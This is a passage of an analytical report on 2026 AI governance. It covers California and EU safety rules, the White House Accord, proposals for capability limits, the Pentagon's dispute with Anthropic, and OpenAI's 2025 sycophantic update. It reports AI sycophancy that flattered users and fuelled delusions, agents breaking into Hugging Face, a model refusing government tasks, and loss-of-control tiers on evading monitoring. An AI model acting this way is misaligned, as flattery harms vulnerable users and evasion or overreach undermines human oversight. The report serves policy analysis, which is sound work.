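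The incentive should be strongest where penalties are high and the company can set the level itself. California lets developers set the level, but its fines are too small to worry a company worth over a trillion dollars. Bad publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general would probably do more damage than the fines. The EU's fines are large enough to affect how a company drafts its framework, but a very vague framework would also prompt questions from the AI Office. So neither system fully meets both conditions.

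A developer also has reasons to keep its promises specific. Customers, recruits and journalists read its safety framework, and California requires it to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing that framework. The developer can therefore weaken a target before explaining why.

### Cyberattacks in OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework offers a way to look for this effect, because OpenAI designed it to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026) and kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside it. In the same announcement, dated 28 May, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

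For cyberattacks, the new document's highest capability level, Tier 3, uses the same two tests as Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework.

However, the two documents define the harm OpenAI is trying to prevent very differently. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document follows California's definition, which covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model could help cause a billion-dollar attack long before it could do everything in Tier 3. Tier 2, which covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, would apply to some of those models, but OpenAI did not lower its top threshold to match the smaller harm. On this point, the law changed OpenAI's definition of harm without changing its existing target.

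The two frameworks differ most in what OpenAI promises to do when a model reaches the top level. Under the Preparedness Framework, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the new framework, it will not deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may continue development and internal use if it judges that risk acceptable. That implies some limit on development, but the new framework does not explicitly require a halt. It also covers internal use only in some cases. The Preparedness Framework was the clearer basis for OpenAI's decision to pause part of its internal work on Astra in August.

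The document OpenAI wrote for regulators omits its promise about halting training, which is likely the promise that would burden it the most. An incentive to promise less would explain the omission, but there is also an innocent explanation. California's and the EU's rules concentrate on models that a company releases or uses, so a lawyer summarising OpenAI's compliance would have had little need to mention a halt in training.

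OpenAI has named a new document as its framework under California's SB 53, which makes it harder for the state to penalise a breach of the older Preparedness Framework. The attorney general could argue that the older document also counts, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The law's ban on misleading statements would still apply if OpenAI misdescribed how it manages such risks.

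Anthropic also has two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53. Mowshowitz cites them and concludes that a developer will, if necessary, write one submission for the law and another "for real". Keeping separate documents may have preserved some ambitious targets, since a company that feared a lawsuit over every sentence might have deleted them. But those targets remain as voluntary as they were before the law.

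### What the laws added

The case that laws only record existing practice is much weaker for disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers could previously keep these assessments to themselves. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

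The public will see little of this directly, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The office must instead produce anonymised summaries each year from January 2027.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The most important AI safety incident of the year, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is not known to have injured anyone or caused a billion dollars of damage. The law's main reporting duty may therefore have applied only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way.

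California's protection for whistleblowers may do more to hold developers to their safety targets. Large developers must let employees who work on critical safety risks report a danger or a breach of the law anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer it accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Former OpenAI directors testified that Altman had misled them. If employees used the reporting channel, a board in that position would now have a source of information independent of the chief executive.

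In Europe, the Code widened the subjects that OpenAI assesses. OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation and added tiers for loss of control, based on whether a model can evade monitoring or secretly insert flaws in software. It called most of these tiers exploratory. To meet the Code, it now decides every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, reviews the framework each year, and draws up a plan to correct any breach it finds. None of these changes by itself requires OpenAI to hold back a model that it would otherwise release.

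### The White House Accord

The US government has asked for some checks that California doesn't require, but it can't enforce them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

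The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers" of control. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing
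- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls and fixing any problems.

The audit and the board committee go further than SB 53, which requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors. But the signatories set no capability threshold and no deadline. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor determines whether they operate "as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

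No agency can fine a signatory for breaking the Accord itself, just as none could enforce the voluntary commitments developers made to the White House in 2023. The Accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

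The government can also shape targets as a buyer, which may work against its role as a regulator. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's federal contract.

### Targets for every developer

Some developers want the government to go further. In June 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the transparency laws the company had supported were "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. On 30 November he expanded his proposal into five principles for a federal law, which *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes in detail.

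Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Every frontier developer would have to host embedded evaluators. There would be a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help build its successors. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

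The last principle departs furthest from SB 53. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds and the protections each one required, then block models that lacked them, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The company would no longer set the level at which it had to stop. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states could in most cases adopt stricter rules. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from being sued for harm it caused.

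Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Even if AI could design and train a successor in a day, a 90-day wait before each generation started on the next would allow at most about four generations a year (365 ÷ 90), and a 60-day wait would allow six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow 26.

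A developer could weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also use the likely exemption for safety research, since some safety work also makes a model more useful. It could keep using existing models for research during the wait. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, argued more broadly in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

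OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

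OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the words that actually come next in a passage of n words, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the passage. But a model that saw the passage in training will score misleadingly well, and much of a model's ability to act on a computer comes from later training that may not improve its predictions of text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore be dangerous to very different degrees, which is presumably why OpenAI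 would also use other tests.

The idea of a common limit predates OpenAI's troubles in 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities, and proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful projects. OpenAI's 2026 proposal is less specific about enforcement and names no agency to apply the limits. Altman described it as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

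Google DeepMind's position is less clear. In its framework, it accepts the argument for common rules, and Google signed the Accord. But Common Dreams judged that Google, like OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, had proposed less detailed and explicit limits than Amodei. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile article, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google has therefore supported common standards in general terms but has not slowed its releases while it waits for them.

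### Who would gain from common limits?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticised Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator towards the industry's own interests. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that only established developers can afford large legal teams, so regulating frontier models would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had said much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. In September, Amodei (2026) had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation drew such accusations.

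Amodei argues that his proposed rule for frontier models would fall entirely or disproportionately on the largest companies. Hot Air disputes this. It reports that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York and about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. If the report is right, Amodei's description of the law doesn't match his company's draft. How much the low threshold would hurt newcomers depends on what the law requires of them and whether it includes a revenue test like California's.

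Hot Air also argues that the plan would restrain American developers while Chinese ones carried on. To address this, Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips and data centres, protecting American models from theft, and cracking down on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. These measures could preserve an American lead for a while, but they would not make Chinese developers follow the same safety rules.

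Other critics fear that the rules would be too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, so companies could continue much as before "with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and a pause in advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

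The best reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that no developer can keep holding back if its competitors do not. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that a single careless company could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved well.

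The race model supports this reasoning, because a team in it could sincerely want a common rule that it would not follow alone. A company's support for a common rule is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave without one.

It is hard to tell whether the rules Anthropic wants would give it an advantage. Hot Air quotes one critic who accuses Amodei of trying to stay ahead of his competitors and another who accuses him of making them wait so that Anthropic can catch up. The company whose models contributed most to its research would lose the most from a waiting period, and that could well be Anthropic.

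Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised Amodei's November essay but said Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The bill would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei asks for nearly the opposite on both points in his essay. As Bullock understands it, Anthropic says the bill was a mistake, an explanation he finds implausible.

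Bullock suggests that legislators write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so they may soon have the chance. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. As long as a veto is likely, a developer can endorse a strict bill with little risk of having to obey it. Its spending on lobbyists and the amendments it asks for in private would be better evidence of what it wants.

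## What happened when the Pentagon demanded fewer limits on use?

The US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to do less about safety, unlike the legislators in California and Europe who wanted developers to do more. In late 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic gave up most of its limits on military use but kept two. The department responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, and two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether it could do so.

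### The two excluded uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The second prohibition covers weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved.

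Both exclusions limit what a customer may do, and Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found them "purely contractual". Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic also enforced the limits through safeguards built into Claude, which may be partly true, since Anthropic trains its models to avoid harmful conduct. But Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the department had it. Claude Gov's monitoring only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't read, and could not block requests. If an officer had broken the rules, the department would have breached its contract, but Anthropic might never have found out.

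### From negotiation to ultimatum

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, an internal platform that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). When Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the platform, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions.

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended this demand to every contract for AI services. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave them 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to the contracts. Hegseth also wanted new models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

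Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract terms by email for three months. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said none of the department's many other vendors had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the restrictions.

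In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. According to a second Fortune report, Anthropic said the department's latest wording made "virtually no progress" on the two exclusions.

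At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

That last sentence was the most dangerous for Anthropic. The department's contract was worth at most $200 million, about what the company took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the military. If they had obeyed Hegseth literally, Anthropic could not have run Claude. In terms of resource dependence theory, Anthropic could easily do without the department's business, but not without the suppliers the department was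 trying to turn against it.

The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

### Two designations, two courts

The department had based its designations of Anthropic on two laws, both written to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. Quartz (2026) reports that the department had never before used such a designation against an American company. Anthropic had to challenge each one in a different court.

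In California, Judge Lin suspended the first designation and Trump's order on 26 March, then ruled against the government on most of the claims on 27 August. The law behind this designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The department had given the company a top-secret facility clearance while both exclusions were in force, and it wrote its four-page risk assessment only after Hegseth had announced the result. By the time of the ruling, it had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism of the government, and that it had given the company no chance to respond first. Her ruling left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

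The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority held that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send the department an altered update, without any finding of malice. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

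The difference between the two laws explains only part of this disagreement. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court rejected the same constitutional complaint on nearly the same events. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and no decision had been reported by early December.

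The department can therefore still keep Claude out of its own procurement but can't enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. Government lawyers had already retreated from the boycott in court, accepting that military contractors could use Claude for unrelated work, according to the law-firm bulletin *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

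Civilian agencies, unlike the Pentagon, are moving back to Claude. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, suspended Claude on the day of Trump's order. On 27 October it announced a new agreement that gives federal, state and local bodies 40% off Claude, with no minimum purchase. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) estimates that about 500 government organisations use the model. The health department, which had disabled Claude in February, now plans to buy it without competitive bidding, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). The GSA agreement does not settle the dispute with the Pentagon, as Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes. It does show that one part of the government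 may want a product that another calls a security risk.

### Who should decide what the military does?

The department's central argument is that Anthropic's limits undermine democratic authority over the military. Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to write the laws that bind them, but they don't elect Anthropic's managers. If the company can rule out a lawful operation, it has a power over national defence that voters can't take away, and a company with worse judgement could claim the same power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a "veto" over military decisions.

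Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's permission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to it. A commander might reasonably worry about depending on a supplier that could object to the next operation.

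The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. That makes it harder to see why the department couldn't exclude them in writing. Its best answer is that terms such as "mass surveillance" have no agreed definition, so a written exclusion would lead to years of argument with the supplier about what it covers.

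In his November interview, Michael said that Anthropic's limits covered battlefield management and weapons development, which would make them much wider than the two exclusions over which the negotiations failed. He may have meant the company's standard terms, or terms that it had offered to give up.

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and argued that it was describing what its product could safely do. Amodei gave a different reason for each of the two exclusions. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to control them, and he offered to work with the department on improving reliability. This limit could be lifted as the technology improves.

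Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A human analyst could study only a few of these records, but an AI model could combine them into a detailed picture of every citizen's life. In his view, the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible, so a rule that allows all lawful uses gives no protection against this kind of surveillance.

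Anthropic also denied that it had a veto, pointing out that it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. This is a good reply as long as another supplier is available. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two exclusions, the department would have had no alternative, and their combined refusal would have worked much like a veto. Some supporters of common safety limits would welcome that result, but they would need to explain why companies should have this power over an elected government.

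The department's argument from democracy justifies ending the contract, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do that. The argument is a much weaker justification for stopping other companies from dealing with Anthropic, because an elected government can change surveillance law or build its own weapons software without punishing a company for declining to help.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

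OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after Trump's order and published part of the contract the next day. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit depends on other rules, including the department's own directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons. The department can rewrite that directive, but OpenAI argued that the contract fixed the rules as they stood when it signed.

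The first published version also relied on existing law to prevent domestic surveillance. After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced on 2 March that it had added a clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also covered personal data that the government buys, which was Amodei's main example. What counts as intentional is still open to argument, but the department had accepted in writing a limit close to one it was punishing Anthropic for demanding. This supports Judge Lin's view that the department punished Anthropic for more than the content of its limits.

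OpenAI relied more than Anthropic on control over the model's behaviour. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety systems under its control and its own security-cleared engineers involved. It could therefore block a request in a way that Anthropic couldn't with Claude Gov. But a technical block protects the public only if OpenAI is prepared to use it on a request the department considers lawful. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the message's tone and said the message was out of date.

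xAI reportedly agreed in February to "all lawful use" of its Grok models on classified systems, and has announced no exceptions like Anthropic's. Google reached a classified agreement in April that, according to press reports, allows any lawful government purpose. It reportedly says that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If so, its limits depend mostly on the law and on what the department considers appropriate. More than 100 Google employees had asked in February for limits like Anthropic's, as Fortune reported.

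| Developer | What the department may do | What the limits rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it refused to give up) | Most lawful uses, but not mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Contract alone, with no means of enforcement on deployed models |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Contract terms tied largely to existing law and policy, and safety systems that OpenAI runs |
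| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Existing law, and a statement of intended use without a veto |
| xAI (as reported) | All lawful uses | Existing law |

Anthropic's refusal formally kept Claude out of the two excluded uses, but it could not stop the department from using other AI for them, because the department had other suppliers within hours. The refusal may have had more effect by influencing OpenAI, which strengthened its surveillance clause within three days, although OpenAI was also facing criticism from its own staff and customers.

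### Did the same pressure end the pause pledge?

On 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum, Anthropic published the policy that removed its general duty to pause. The timing led some observers to suspect that the Pentagon had forced the company to weaken its main safety promise.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued against the link. The case for his conclusion is strong. The ultimatum can't have caused the rewrite, because there wasn't time between the meeting and the end of the day to draft a long policy with separate plans for each danger and get a board to approve it. In Judge Lin's account of the negotiations, the department asked for changes to Anthropic's usage terms, not to its rules about when to stop training. The pledge would also have been an odd concession, because it gave the department nothing it had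 requested, and two days later Anthropic refused what the department did want.

An indirect link between the Pentagon's demands and Anthropic's policy rewrite is harder to rule out. The department first demanded unrestricted use in autumn 2025, when Anthropic may already have been drafting the new policy. Hegseth's January strategy rewarded suppliers that moved quickly, and a company that might have to pause for months would have been a less attractive supplier. When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it said the political climate had come to favour competitiveness over safety. The department could have contributed slightly to that climate even if nobody at Anthropic discussed the pledge with it.

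Dated drafts of the policy would largely settle whether the Pentagon dispute caused the rewrite. If Anthropic wrote the conditional version of its duty to pause before autumn 2025, the dispute can't have caused the change. If the duty disappeared from the drafts in January or February, the minutes of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust might show why. Messages between the staff who negotiated with the department and those who wrote the policy would also help. The emails between Amodei and Michael are already in the court file, and a request in them to change the pause pledge would be direct evidence of a link. Until such evidence appears, the Pentagon is a possible background influence on the rewrite, but competition between developers, which Anthropic gave as its main reason, explains it better.

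Anthropic kept two limits that week at a foreseeable and possibly enormous cost. Hegseth had told its leaders what would happen if they refused. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and Anthropic told the court that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", though this was its own forecast in a lawsuit. Judge Lin's March order prevented much of the damage, but Amodei could not have known when he refused that a court would step in.

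The two exclusions were therefore binding targets in February 2026. The pause pledge was not tested in the same way, because Anthropic changed it before it had to pause. Under the same board, the same managers dropped a pledge they thought rivals had made pointless but kept two exclusions that a rival was ready to undercut within hours. The race model can explain the first decision but not the second. Anthropic may have treated them differently because a company that refuses one customer loses that customer's business, while a company that pauses for long could lose its place at the frontier. Another possible reason is that the exclusions concerned harm Claude itself might do immediately. Anthropic could keep Claude from doing that harm whatever its rivals did, but it could not prevent a catastrophe caused by a rival's model by pausing alone.

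Anthropic kept the exclusions but conceded most of its other restrictions on military use. It had removed some for national security customers before the dispute, and it offered to remove more when the department asked.

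## How do customers and users change what a developer aims for?

The Pentagon told Anthropic what it wanted and set a deadline. Few customers can do that, but a bank can put a condition in its contract, and a subscriber can complain or cancel. In each case the customer is making a deliberate demand, and someone at the developer has to decide whether to agree.

Customers can also change a model without asking for anything. When people press the thumbs-up button under a ChatGPT answer, or come back the next day, they leave data about what they like. If a developer trains its next model on these data, or uses them to choose between versions, users' tastes shape how the model behaves. This can move the model away from one of the developer's safety aims even though no user wanted that and no manager proposed it, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

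### The sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

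Part of the cause was reinforcement learning, a stage of training that scores the model's own answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

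OpenAI's account doesn't give the weight of each signal, but invented numbers show how the problem can arise. Someone asks a model about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody has decided that flattery is acceptable.

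User approval then helped determine which version OpenAI released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI compared these in A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different versions. Four employees said users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

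These trials were a poor check on the training because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. Results were also good on offline tests, which use stored questions instead of live users, but none measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test to enforce that aim. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned malicious users, but in this case the model's behavior put users themselves at risk.

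The two accounts differ on how clearly staff warned of the problem. OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some thought the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its public account suggests.

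OpenAI accepts that it could have either held the update back because of the testers' impressions or released it because of the numbers. It chose to release the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. Users' complaints thus led OpenAI to correct a fault that their measured preferences had encouraged. Someone can enjoy one compliment and still dislike a chatbot that praises everything, and an A/B test of which of two answers people prefer won't detect that dislike.

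The withdrawal did not get rid of sycophancy. OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which Altman also appeared to regard as too sycophantic, since he complained about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The late-March version remained the default while some users' conversations with ChatGPT became dangerous. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT that year. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases aren't enough to determine how often such crises occur, or how many would have happened with a less agreeable chatbot.

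OpenAI also changed its criteria for releasing a model. It promised to treat hallucination (confident invention of facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its testers' impressions. Under this rule, the doubts about HH could have stopped its release. But the rule doesn't define how strong a tester's doubts must be, so a manager who likes the usage figures could still overrule them.

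### Daily use as a goal

OpenAI once judged its work mainly by whether its researchers' demonstrations impressed people. When the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, some employees asked why it would matter how often people used a product, according to Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025. Turley and the product team did care about usage, and by April 2025 the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of an update's success.

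That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Whether such a goal conflicts with safety depends on how the company meets it. The goal is based on the number of users, not hours of use, so a student who checks one equation a day counts as much as someone who talks to ChatGPT all night. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, called the company's aim "healthy engagement" and said that people return to a product because it is useful. They often do, but they also return to a chatbot they depend on emotionally. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included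 a month-long trial with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, but it does mean that a company can't tell from usage alone whether its users are doing well.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI managers had a usage target and a deadline, but not that the company removed a safeguard to reach the 5% goal. After August 2025, safety staff estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people.

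### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, wasn't connecting with users. It validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

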